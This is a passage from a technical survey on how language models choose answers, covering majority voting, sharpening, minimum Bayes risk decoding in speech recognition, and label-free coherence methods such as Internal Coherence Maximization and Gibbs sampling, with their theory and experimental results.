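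Their results compare one sharpened sample with one ordinary sample, so they don't conflict with the case for voting. Sharpening improves a single sample whenever it makes the right answer more likely, but it improves a vote only if the right answer stays more likely than any wrong answer. Suppose sharpening raises the right answer from 40% to 45% and a wrong one from 30% to 50%. A single sample is now more likely to be right, but a vote over many samples goes from right to wrong.

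*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) reports this pattern in practice. Yang, Sun and Ma compared a vote over eight ordinary chains with a vote over chains sharpened at β = 4, across three models and three benchmarks. Sharpening lowered accuracy in seven of the nine combinations, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In the setting they examined most closely, right answers gained probability overall, but the strongest wrong answers gained more.

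The second order, which sums first, keeps the answer that wins the vote. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) sample from this distribution in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* and note that it becomes self-consistency as β grows. Their method can handle computer programs, where a plain vote fails because two correct solutions rarely have identical text. It scored higher than sharpening whole texts on mathematics and coding tests and ran up to 38 times faster. On mathematics, where a program can easily check whether two answers match, it came close to majority voting but did not match it.

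Some sharpening of the reasoning may still help, since a model's more probable chains may also be its better ones. In *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) raise each chain's probability to one power, add up the results for each answer, and then raise those totals to another power. They favour a mild first power and a stronger second one. This had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark.

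### What more samples can and can't guarantee

A vote over a few chains can pick the wrong winner by chance. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on this risk. If the most probable answer leads the runner-up by γ, and there are k possible answers, a vote over N independent samples returns the most probable one with a probability of at least:

1 − (k − 1) × e^(−Nγ²/2)

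In the example with eleven chains, B leads C by 0.10, so the bound requires 738 samples to guarantee that B wins the vote with 95% probability. A normal approximation suggests that a little over 200 would be enough. If the lead were 0.30, the bound would require only a ninth of the 738 samples.

Extra samples make the vote a better estimate of the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right. If the correct answer is C, a single sampled chain is right 35% of the time, but a very large vote is almost never right. Over a whole benchmark, the accuracy of self-consistency therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is correct, a limit that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls the "modal ceiling". *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) concludes that agreement among samples can't replace a check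 against known answers, because voting removes random variation but not systematic bias.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, prove a similar result for MBR with other utilities. They define regret as the expected utility lost by using the sampled choice in place of the best possible output, where the expectation is over the outputs that people would give. With probability at least 1 − δ:

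regret ≤ 3 × √(log(1/δ)/N) + (36/N) × √(d log d) + 2W

The first two terms shrink as N grows. For large N the first one dominates, and halving it takes four times as many samples. The last term doesn't shrink because W measures the distance between the model's distribution and the human one, so, as with voting, more samples cannot correct a wrong model.

The theorem assumes that utility lies between 0 and 1 and equals the inner product of two lists of d numbers, one list for each output, with d at least 4. The fraction of matching answers fits this assumption. For ten yes-or-no questions, each answer set can be written as a list of 20 zeros and ones, with one entry for each possible answer. The inner product of two lists is the number of matches, and dividing it by ten gives a utility between 0 and 1. If the model's distribution is perfect and δ is 0.05, the bound on the loss in this example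 is about 44 percentage points with a thousand samples and 8 with ten thousand. With 64 samples the bound is above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the bound to be tight.

They also assume that the candidates include every possible output. The proof needs the best output to be among the candidates, which sampling doesn't ensure. With the three claims, the loss from choosing among sampled sets stays the same however many samples there are. Building the answer set one question at a time avoids the problem.

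For exact match, Ichihara and colleagues derive a separate bound with a similar rate. They suggest that, at least in several cases, MBR with other utilities approaches its best output faster than a search for the most probable output does. Their evidence is weak because it compares two upper bounds, either of which may be far above the true loss.

### MBR in modern speech recognition

MBR began in speech recognition, but modern speech recognition systems mostly use beam search. Beam search builds a transcript word by word, keeping a few of the most probable partial transcripts at each step, to approximate the most probable full transcript. Jinnai compared the two methods on English and Japanese speech, mainly with versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. For MBR, he sampled up to 64 transcripts of each recording and used BLEU as the utility. He didn't use word error rate as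 the utility because he was also evaluating the results with it, which would have made MBR look better than it was.

The table gives English word error rates, with beam search at its best setting. The noisy recordings have background noise as loud as the speech.

| Recordings and model | Beam search | MBR with 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, Whisper small | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Audiobooks, Whisper medium | 5.9% | 4.0% |
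| Audiobooks, Whisper large | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Noisy audiobooks, Whisper large | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Noisy parliamentary speeches, Whisper large | 11.7% | 9.8% |
| Noisy meetings, Whisper large | 38.0% | 56.8% |

On the clean audiobooks, MBR needed only four samples to beat beam search with all three models. It also made fewer errors than beam search in seven other languages, including Arabic (25.9% against 30.5%) and Thai (35.4% against 36.6%), and at every noise level Jinnai tried. The advantage was less clear outside the Whisper family. On the audiobooks, a small model from another family had an error rate of 4.7% using MBR with eight samples, compared with 4.2% using the widest beam search.

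MBR did badly on the meetings because people in them often say a single word, such as "yeah" or "hmm". If one sampled transcript is "yeah" and another is "yes", they share no words, so BLEU does not count them as similar. All the candidates can then have nearly the same score, which makes the choice between them almost arbitrary. MBR's error rate was much higher than beam search's on utterances of fewer than six words.

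MBR also left plenty of room for a better rule. In one test on clean audiobooks, beam search had an error rate of 4.2% and MBR 3.3%. Choosing whichever of the 64 samples was closest to the true transcript would have given an error rate of 1.3%.

These results fit the theory, since word error rate gives credit for each correct word and beam search looks for the most probable whole transcript. They don't isolate the choice of rule as well as Tomov and colleagues' comparison does, because beam search can miss the most probable transcript and MBR uses much more computing power. With 64 samples, MBR has to generate 64 transcripts and make about 4,000 comparisons for each recording. Jinnai recommends MBR for jobs where accuracy matters more than speed.

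### Separate votes can contradict each other

Self-consistency makes a model's answer to one question more stable. "Consistency" here refers to agreement among samples for that question. Each question has its own prompt, samples and vote, so nothing in the method makes the answers to different questions agree.

Suppose 60% of a model's chains on "Is 91 a prime number?" end in yes, and 70% of its chains on "Is 91 divisible by 7?" also end in yes. Majority voting would then select yes for both questions, even though the two answers contradict each other. Sampling more chains would make this contradiction more certain, and training the model on its majority votes would teach it both answers.

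No consistent joint distribution could have produced these percentages, unlike in the example of the three claims, where a consistent joint distribution had inconsistent marginal modes. If 91 were prime with probability 0.6 and divisible by 7 with probability 0.7, both would have to be true at least 30% of the time, which is impossible. So the model must have the wrong probability for at least one answer. Someone who looked at both questions together could see this and might then notice that 7 × 13 = 91, but voting on each question separately can't make use of the conflict.

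## How do label-free methods search for a coherent set of answers?

A method that scores the two answers about 91 together can use the conflict between them. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which produced the self-generated labels in the blog-post experiment, searches for labels that a model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. Qiu and colleagues instead use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one answer given all the others. Both methods favour answers that fit together, but they have different targets.

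### What ICM scores

ICM hides each label in turn and has the model predict it, with all the other labelled questions in the prompt. Mutual predictability is the sum of the resulting log-probabilities:

mutual predictability of y = log p(y₁ | all other answers) + … + log p(yₙ | all other answers)

A commenter on the forum post by Wen and colleagues compared this search to cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back part of a dataset and predicting it from the rest. Unlike cross-validation, the search changes the labels until each can be predicted well from the others.

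Labels that follow a single rule known to the model get a high score. But so do labels that are all the same. After a long list of statements marked "True", a model expects the next one to be marked "True" as well, almost regardless of its content. Wen and colleagues call this a degenerate solution, and they subtract a penalty for contradictions to rule it out:

score of y = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

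One simple constraint is that two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be correct. Another is that if response A is better than response B, then B isn't better than A. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the constraints aren't fully label-free. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, explain that ICM uses the answer key to group the answers to each question. Two answers must get the same label if both are right or both are wrong, and different labels otherwise. The algorithm is given these groups but not which group is right.

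The penalty for contradictions is weak on its own. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, and their formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so one contradiction lowers the score by 2 points. Increasing the probability of one label from 50% to 52% raises the score by about as much. This may be why maximizing the score still left many contradictions. Wen and colleagues added a separate repair step to deal with them.

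### How ICM searches

With a thousand yes-or-no questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answer sets, far too many to score. ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Pick eight questions at random, label them at random, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a question, which may already have a label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable with the other labelled questions in the prompt.
4. Repair any contradictions this causes.
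5. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change with a probability that depends on the size of the fall, and otherwise undo it.
6. Return to step 2.

Starting with eight labels is a compromise between labeling no questions and labeling all of them. With no labels, the first answers are zero-shot and little better than guesses. If every question starts with a random or zero-shot label, the search often gets stuck near that poor starting point. Eight labels are enough to show the format, and later steps can still correct them.

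Step 2 is more likely to sample unlabelled questions that share a constraint with a labelled one, for example by making them 100 times as likely to come up, so contradictions appear early. To resolve a contradiction between two questions, the algorithm lists every consistent way to label them and picks the one with the highest score. If two solutions with different final numbers are both marked correct, it can mark only the first correct, only the second correct, or neither.

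Repair comes before the decision in step 5 because a correct new label may contradict several wrong ones that agree with each other. If the search scored the new label immediately, that label would look like the mistake. Repairing first lets the search change the old labels instead.

Step 5 uses a rule from simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some changes that lower the score early on so that it doesn't get stuck. If a change alters the score by a negative amount Δ, the chance of keeping it is e^(Δ/T). The temperature T starts at 10 and falls to about 3.0 by the tenth step and 1.3 by the thousandth. A change that lowers the score by 5 points therefore has a 61% chance of being kept at the start, but about a 2% chance after a thousand steps.

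Adding a label also adds another negative term to the sum. If the model gives a new label 90% probability and the other labels are as predictable as before, the score falls by 5.3 points, even though the new label is probably right. A new label raises the score only if it makes the existing labels more predictable. Wen and colleagues note that a large α can cause too many rejections, and they sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 when the search is slow. In batches of 128, ICM averaged two to four steps per label.

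Each step takes a lot of computation because the model has to predict every existing label again. Shrivastava and colleagues estimate that a batch of n questions needs at least about n/2 model runs per question, so the total grows with n². For 256 questions that is about 33,000 runs, which took hours with a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end graphics processors.

Wen and colleagues also have a version for long texts, which don't fit into one prompt. It divides the labelled questions into groups, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all but one group, and relabels the group left out. If labels conflict, it keeps the one the model is most confident in and changes the others to match. This version doesn't compute the full score or use annealing.

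### Mutual predictability is not joint probability

Qiu and colleagues' coherence, the logarithm of the joint probability, predicts each answer only from the answers before it:

coherence of y = log₂ p(y₁) + log₂ p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log₂ p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The two formulas look similar, but coherence includes the probability of the first answer, which the model predicts without seeing any others. In mutual predictability, the model predicts each answer from all the others. A set can therefore score well on mutual predictability because its answers imply each other, even if the model assigns the whole set a very low probability.

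The sauce example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that only 1% of people put mayo on both their burgers and their fries, and that each of the four non-mayo pairs has probability 0.2475. Even so, anyone who puts mayo on one also puts it on the other.

| Answer set | Joint probability | Coherence (bits) | Mutual predictability (bits) | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo, mayo | 0.01 | −6.64 | 0 | 1% |
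| Mustard, ketchup | 0.2475 | −2.01 | −2 | 49.5% |

Given mayo on the fries, mayo on the burger is certain, and vice versa, so both terms are log₂ 1 = 0, the highest possible value. Given ketchup on the fries, mustard on the burger has a probability of one half, so both terms for mustard and ketchup are −1. Maximizing mutual predictability therefore selects mayo on both, which is wrong for 99% of people. In this table, the joint mode and the marginal modes agree on mustard and ketchup (tied with the other non-mayo pairs), so a conflict between them doesn't cause the error.

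This is a calculation on a toy table, and nobody should read it as an estimate of ICM's accuracy. It does show that ICM's score has a target of its own. The reason is visible if the score is rewritten using the definition of conditional probability:

mutual predictability of y = n × log p(y) − [log p(y without y₁) + … + log p(y without yₙ)]

Here "y without y₁" means all the answers except the first. The subtraction cancels the penalty for an improbable set whenever the remaining answers are as improbable as the full set.

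Mutual predictability can also fail to distinguish a rule from its opposite. Suppose a model gives 80% probability to a batch of labels that marks the better response in each pair, and 20% to the batch with every label reversed. In either batch, any label follows with certainty from the others, so both have a mutual predictability of 0, and neither contains a contradiction. Coherence scores the first batch 2 bits higher, because log₂ (0.8/0.2) = 2. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two scores nearly agree when there are many weakly dependent questions and extra examples barely change the predictions. That condition fails here because the first label determines all the others.

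Giving every question the same label exploits this weakness, but switching to joint probability doesn't necessarily solve the problem. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.001 to 100 statements all being true, and otherwise treat them as independent, with 50 each 80% likely to be true and 50 each 80% likely to be false. The marginal modes mark 50 true and 50 false, with an expected accuracy of about 80%, but their joint probability is only about 0.0000000002 (0.8^100). Marking every statement true is five million times as probable, so it is the joint mode, even though its expected accuracy is 50%. Its mutual predictability is also higher, at almost exactly 0 compared with −32 bits for the marginal modes.

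Gadetsky and colleagues ran into the same degenerate solution when they maximized joint probability directly. They prevent it by adding a reward for variety across the batch. This reward is highest when all the possible answers are equally common, so it favors balanced labels even if the true ones are unbalanced. ICM's constraints don't have this bias, but they only help if the questions come in groups whose members can't all have the same label. For instance, the rule that two different answers can't both be correct prevents marking everything true, but allows marking everything false.

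### Gibbs sampling and the power β

Finding the joint mode directly is as impractical as finding ICM's best score. Qiu and colleagues therefore sample answer sets, using a standard algorithm from statistics:

1. Start with any answer set.
2. Pick a question at random.
3. Put all the other questions and their current answers in the prompt, and compute the probability of each possible answer to the chosen question.
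4. Raise these probabilities to the power β, rescale them to add up to 1, and draw a new answer.
5. Return to step 2.

If the current answers are mustard for the burger and ketchup for the fries, and the sampler picks the burger, it draws a new burger answer using only people who have ketchup on their fries. Half of them use mustard on their burgers and half use something else, so the new answer is equally likely to be mustard or something else. The sampler always accepts the new answer, without comparing scores.

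After enough redraws, an answer set appears in proportion to its joint probability raised to the power β:

long-run probability of y = p(y)^β / (sum of p(y′)^β over all answer sets y′)

This follows from comparing two sets that differ only in their answer to question i. If order makes no difference, question i can go last in the product that gives the joint probability. The earlier factors are then the same for both sets, so the ratio of their joint probabilities equals the ratio of the two probabilities in step 3. When both sets appear in the proportions above, moves from the first to the second are therefore as frequent as moves back, and the proportions do not change.

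The sampler can find either the marginal modes or the joint mode, depending on β and on whether the user counts answers to each question or keeps whole sets of answers. At β = 1, it draws from the joint distribution, so taking the most frequent answer to each question gives the marginal modes. As β grows, the samples concentrate on the joint mode.

In the original sauce table, mustard appears in two of the four non-mayo pairs, so mayo becomes the most frequent burger answer when 0.30^β exceeds 2 × 0.175^β, or when β is above log 2 / log(0.30/0.175) ≈ 1.29. Counting gives the marginal modes until β passes that threshold, and then gives the joint mode. At β = 2, 42% of the samples have mayo and 29% have mustard.

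With larger batches, an answer set like "all true" can become likely at a lower β. In the example of 100 statements, "all true" has one chance in a thousand at β = 1 and about three chances in four at β = 1.2. Even a moderate β can have a drastic effect because the power applies to the probability of the whole set, which is a product of 100 factors for the mixed labels.

### What the convergence theorem leaves open

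If an answer set is picked at random from all those the sampler has visited, its distribution approaches the one given by the formula above as the number of redraws grows without limit, whatever the starting answers. Qiu and colleagues state this as a theorem and present it as a standard result.

It requires that the sampler can get from any answer set to any other, which the zeros in the sauce table prevent. The sampler changes one answer at a time, so to get from mustard and ketchup to the joint mode, mayo and mayo, it would have to pass through a set with mayo on just one of the two, and nobody in the table has that. It therefore finds the joint mode only if it starts there, and then it never leaves.

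The theorem holds even when some probabilities are tiny, but the sampler may then be too slow to be useful. Qiu and colleagues' full table gives each combination of mayo and another sauce a small probability ε, taken from the non-mayo pairs. With ε = 0.001 and β = 1, a sampler starting from mustard and ketchup needs about 700 redraws on average to reach mayo and mayo, the joint mode. Raising β to 4 makes that mode dominant in the long run, but increases the average to about 3.7 billion redraws because the higher power makes the improbable intermediate step far less likely.

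Statisticians call this slow mixing. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge it and recommend a moderate β and early stopping. They describe their method as tractable because each redraw takes little compute and the sampler reached coherent sets in a feasible number of rounds in their experiments. It isn't guaranteed to find the most coherent set. Slow mixing is also a nuisance at β = 1 because consecutive answer sets differ in at most one answer, so a thousand of them give much less reliable counts than a thousand independent samples.

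Redrawing one answer at a time is also slow if the model must be fine-tuned each time. For this case, Qiu and colleagues keep a random share of the answers, train or prompt the model on those, and redraw the rest at once. They expect this to be close to Gibbs sampling when the share kept is close to 100%. When the share is small, the model redraws most of the answers at once, so these new answers can't influence each other until a later round.

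A more basic difficulty is that the proof assumes a question can be moved to the end of the list without changing any probabilities, which is only approximately true of real models. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement called the martingale property. If a model makes up further examples from its own predictions before answering a question, its answer should on average be the same as if it had answered immediately, because the made-up examples contain no new information. On three simple synthetic tasks, they found violations in models from the Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. The property held for short runs of made-up examples, but predictions drifted over longer ones. These models are old, so the size of the drift is weak evidence about current ones, but next-token training does not guarantee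 that it will disappear.

When order matters, there may be no joint distribution that fits all the model's predictions. In an extreme case, a model might answer question A the same way as question B 90% of the time when B comes first, but answer B the same way as A only 10% of the time when A comes first. The sampler would end up giving matching answers half the time, which fits neither prediction. As Qiu and colleagues point out, their algorithm still runs in such cases and still favours answers that are predictable from the others, but the theorem no longer identifies what it converges to. They leave open how large the error is for real models.

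### Debate and bootstrapping as coherence search

Qiu and colleagues argue that two older methods of self-improvement are also searches for coherence. One is debate, in which one copy of a model argues for a claim and another argues against it. Qiu and colleagues treat the two arguments as a set of answers to the questions "Why is it correct?" and "Why is it incorrect?". Each debater redraws its argument given the opponent's latest one, just as the Gibbs sampler redraws one answer given the rest. A coherent outcome is a pair of arguments in which each debater anticipates the other. Reaching a verdict on the claim would require a further step.

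They call debate an exact instance of coherence optimization, which is true if the debaters take turns. In their written algorithm, however, both debaters reply at the same time to what the other said in the previous round. This creates two separate chains of replies, and the two arguments in any one round come from different chains, so in the long run those arguments are independent. With the sauces at β = 1, mayo and mayo would come up 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of the time instead of 30%, and the most frequent pairs would be the marginal modes. Pairing each argument with the reply to it would restore the right distribution.

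In simple bootstrapping, the model answers the questions in a single pass, with all its earlier answers in the prompt, and never revises any. At β = 1, this follows the product formula for the joint probability, so one pass gives an exact sample from the joint distribution without any mixing time. Qiu and colleagues prove that for β near 1, the error is at most proportional to |β − 1|, provided that predictions stabilize as the prompt grows.

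At values further from 1, bootstrapping can move in the wrong direction. The table shows how often each procedure gives mayo and mayo. Where a procedure needs it, vanishingly small probabilities replace the zeros in the sauce table.

| β | Gibbs sampling, or debate in turns | Simple bootstrapping, burger first | Debate with simultaneous replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| 2 | 42% | 27% | 18% |
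| 4 | 68% | 21% | 47% |
| 8 | 95% | 13% | 90% |

Bootstrapping first chooses what goes on the burger. Mayo is the least popular choice there, and raising the probabilities to a higher power makes it rarer still. Bootstrapping then chooses what goes with the fries, given what was chosen for the burger. Lowering a model's temperature fails to sharpen the distribution over whole texts for the same reason, because it also sharpens one choice at a time.

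Shrivastava and colleagues use "bootstrapping" for a different procedure that works in rounds. The model first labels a random subset of the questions zero-shot. Some of those questions, with their labels, become the examples in prompts for labelling another subset, which then supplies examples for the next round. They typically used eight examples and then 128 for few-shot prompting. Half the examples in each prompt are labelled true and half false, which keeps the model from repeating a single label.

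This procedure has no explicit target because it never scores a whole answer set. Shrivastava and colleagues note that it may still raise mutual predictability indirectly, because each new label is the one that best fits the existing ones. The number of model runs grows only linearly with the number of questions, and labelling a thousand questions took about 40 minutes with the same 70-billion-parameter model. Canavan and colleagues say the procedure's labels are about as accurate as ICM's.

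Gadetsky and colleagues' prompting method is similar. It starts from zero-shot answers and, in every round, redraws each answer with a random selection of the previous round's answers in the prompt. They liken this to Gibbs sampling and say it implicitly maximizes joint probability. Both descriptions can fit the early rounds, when more probable answer sets replace a poor starting set. But the method draws answers without sharpening (β = 1), and a Gibbs sampler at that setting keeps moving among plausible answer sets instead of settling on the joint mode, the most probable set.

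Their fine-tuning method does aim for the joint mode. A copy of the model labels each question separately, and the original model computes the joint probability of those labels. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the copy to increase the sum of that probability and the reward for variety. Since a whole dataset won't fit into one prompt, the original model scores random groups of N questions.

The group size, N, changes which answers score highest. With N = 1, each question is scored alone and the zero-shot answers score highest. These are the marginal modes if order makes no difference. With N equal to the size of the whole batch, the joint mode scores highest, leaving aside the reward for variety. In the sauce example, scoring two questions together instead of one at a time changes the best answers from mustard and ketchup to mayo and mayo.

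## What has coherent labelling gained and lost in experiments?

Language models usually label a batch of questions far more accurately when they can see answers to other questions in the batch than when they answer each one zero-shot. On several tasks, training on these labels has worked almost as well as training on correct ones. But methods that use less compute achieve most of this gain, and some runs lose accuracy the longer they continue. The experiments also don't show how much of the remaining error comes from choosing the joint mode instead of the marginal modes.

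### Three causes of wrong labels

Coherent labels can be wrong because of the rule, the search or the model.

If the probabilities are right and the search works perfectly, but the rule still picks the less accurate of two answer sets, then the rule is at fault. This happens with the joint mode in the sauce example.

Missing the highest-scoring answer set is a search error, but it doesn't always lower accuracy. For example, a Gibbs sampler that starts at (mustard, ketchup) may never reach the joint mode, (mayo, mayo), but all four pairs it visits have higher expected accuracy than (mayo, mayo).

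When the model's probabilities don't match the world, the error is in the model. If most people put mustard on their burgers but the model is confident that they use mayo, both rules will reproduce the error in their labels.

With an answer key, researchers can partly separate these causes. If the correct labels have a higher score than the labels the search returned, the search has failed. If they have a lower score, searching for longer won't help, and the problem is in the rule or the model. Researchers can tell those two apart only by taking the joint mode and the marginal modes from the same probabilities and checking both against the answer key. Most of the experiments below report accuracy without the scores, so their results often fit more than one cause.

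### ICM compared with human and correct labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three standard tasks, which they turned into true-or-false questions. In TruthfulQA, the model judged whether a proposed answer was correct. In GSM8K, it judged language models' solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. In Alpaca, it judged which of two replies to a user was more helpful and harmless. Each training set had between 2,048 and 2,560 examples.

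The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other two tasks. They had a model learn from each set of labels, then measured its accuracy on new examples. The table also includes the author-gender task.

| Task | Zero-shot | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 48% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) |
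| TruthfulQA | about 60% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) |
| Alpaca | about 50% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |
| Author gender | about 65% | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct) |

ICM came within about a point of the correct labels on the three tasks that had them. On Alpaca, it beat the human labels by 2.5 points. The human labels used for training came from one annotator per example, while the test answers came from a majority of four, so ICM beat individual annotators rather than a careful consensus.

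It also did much better than Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), an older label-free method that looks for a direction in a model's internal activations along which contradictory statements get opposite values. CCS reached 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca.

Wen and colleagues produced the GPT-4o labels by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the majority. This per-question rule did worse than ICM on every task. But GPT-4o is a different model, trained with a great deal of human feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

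ICM's errors seem to do less harm than random ones. Wen and colleagues made other sets of labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors. When they used each set as examples in a prompt, ICM's labels always worked better. They suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task, even where they are wrong.

The search was also fairly robust to bad initial labels. With the 8-billion-parameter model on TruthfulQA, starting with every label wrong lowered the final accuracy only moderately. Even with a normal start, this model was somewhat less accurate than when it was trained on correct labels, whereas the 70-billion-parameter model was about as accurate either way.

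The ban on contradictions mattered far more on some tasks than on others. Without it, ICM almost always gave every Alpaca example the same label, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA. Identical labels score highly on mutual predictability, so a more thorough search would make the Alpaca failures more common.

### Training an assistant without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used the long-text version of ICM on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then used that model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning over 250,000 episodes. They trained a second assistant the same way, except that its reward model learned from the human labels Anthropic uses in production.

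A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus then graded both assistants' responses to prompts from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The assistants' average scores were about the same. The assistant without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. It also learned faster, 2.5 times as fast on chat. Because the grader was a reward model, these results are weaker evidence about what people would prefer.

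The reward models that trained the assistants differed more clearly. With 5,000 examples each, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, most reward models did little better than guessing, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM's labels were slightly better than the human ones.

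ICM looks better when human labels are scarce. Training on 5,000 ICM labels beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% with Haiku and 6% with Sonnet. The case for replacing human labels is weaker when a developer can afford thousands of good ones, especially in mathematics.

### How much of the gain simpler methods recover

Some of ICM's advantage over zero-shot prompting comes from showing the model what the task looks like. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues used the same tasks and Llama models, but put examples with random labels in the prompt. They measured how much this closed the gap between zero-shot prompting and a prompt full of correctly labelled examples. For instance, if zero-shot prompting got 50% right and correct labels got 70%, a method that got 60% would close half the gap. The researchers also combined bootstrapping in rounds with a ban on contradictions, and tried both methods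 as a source of labels for fine-tuning.

| Labels | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping without contradictions | 83–100% | 91–99% |

On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within a point of that achieved by prompts with correct labels. Correct labels made more difference on GSM8K, where accuracy peaked at about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones. Preferring the model's most confident answers as examples helped on TruthfulQA in the first round of bootstrapping, but made little difference after more rounds.

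A still simpler method is more directly relevant to the choice between coherent and separate answers, because it does not check whether answers to different problems predict one another. For each mathematics problem, it marks as true the proposed solution in which the model has the most zero-shot confidence, along with any others that reach the same number, and marks the rest false. If the model gives every solution less than a 50% chance of being right, the method marks them all false. Fine-tuning on these labels almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels for GSM8K and Alpaca, but not for TruthfulQA.

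This leaves little room for mutual predictability to improve the labels on those two tasks. It doesn't quite show that answering each question separately is enough, because Shrivastava and colleagues had the model label 512 examples and train on them before labelling the next 512, so earlier answers could still influence later ones through training.

Two problems make ICM's original results look better than they should. One is that the TruthfulQA answers are grouped by whether they are right. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. The answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are in one group, so they must all get the same label. A model can then label Saint Petersburg wrong just by identifying London as a capital. Contradictory answers also look odd in a prompt that marks them all true,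 which may push the search further towards the right label.

Wen and colleagues found their results suspiciously good, so they reran ICM on a copy of the data without the labels. That check would not detect this leak if the copy still contained the groups. The leak also makes the comparison with GPT-4o on TruthfulQA unfair, since GPT-4o judged each answer separately.

The other problem is a stray space at the end of the prompts. Llama models are rarely trained on a space followed by a separate word, and after such a prompt they tend to predict a number. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and random-label accuracy more. On the author-gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75%, up from the original 65%, and an accuracy with correct labels of about 78%, down from 80%. Any label-free method therefore had a gap of about three points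 to close, rather than fifteen. They think the prompt format may explain part of the difference from the original results.

These results come from small training sets. With about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly ten more points on GSM8K and Alpaca. The simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data. Generating the labels once and leaving them fixed prevented that collapse, but the extra data still brought no improvement. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the model learns something new in larger training runs, which it can't do from labels drawn from its existing knowledge. They did not test ICM at this size.

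### Runs that lose accuracy as they continue

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM with its official code, after confirming the settings with Wen and colleagues. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256. On author gender, it reached about 65%, then fell to about 60%. Other researchers reported similar problems to them.

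Stopping the Alpaca run at its peak would have given good labels, but finding the peak requires the correct answers. The cause of the fall is unclear. Accuracy fell from 75% to 46%, which is close to guessing, so the model hadn't simply switched to the opposite rule. That would have left 25% of the labels correct. Either the score kept rising as accuracy fell, in which case a better search would have made things worse, or the score fell too, in which case the search had failed. Shrivastava and colleagues published only the accuracy curves, so we can't tell which happened.

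Other researchers have run ICM successfully. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei used it to label moral judgements with four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 examples from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model, better than zero-shot prompting of either the base or the chat versions.

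Results on a second collection varied by type of question. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which of two situations was more pleasant. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on the pleasantness questions rose from 52% to 60%.

Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM cut errors on statements about the rights of different social groups to 4.1%, from 12.0% with zero-shot base models and 9.9% with chat models. But this test counts affirming a right as correct for every group, so a method that tends to repeat one label could score well for that reason alone.

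Gibbs sampling shows a similar gap between the best point in a run and the end. Qiu and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model, which had to solve GSM8K problems rather than just judge solutions. They did 100 runs with different random seeds, each with 100 problems and 40 rounds. In each round they kept a random share of the answers in the prompt and redrew the rest. Because early runs sometimes collapsed, the researchers drew new answers from an equal mixture of two distributions, one with the current answers in the prompt and the other with the initial answers.

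Accuracy started at 24.9% and ended at 35.6% when a quarter of the answers were kept each time. Qiu and colleagues also report an average peak of 45.9%, which they calculated from the most accurate round of each run. Someone labelling new problems could not tell when to stop at that round, because identifying it requires the answer key.

Picking the best round also makes luck look like progress. If a run stayed at 35% and varied only by chance, the best of 40 independent readings on 100 questions would average about 45%. The true effect of luck is smaller, because consecutive rounds share answers and so aren't independent. A later experiment by Qiu and colleagues measures this effect directly, because it also averages the runs before picking the best round. It includes 200 problems that never appeared in the sampling.

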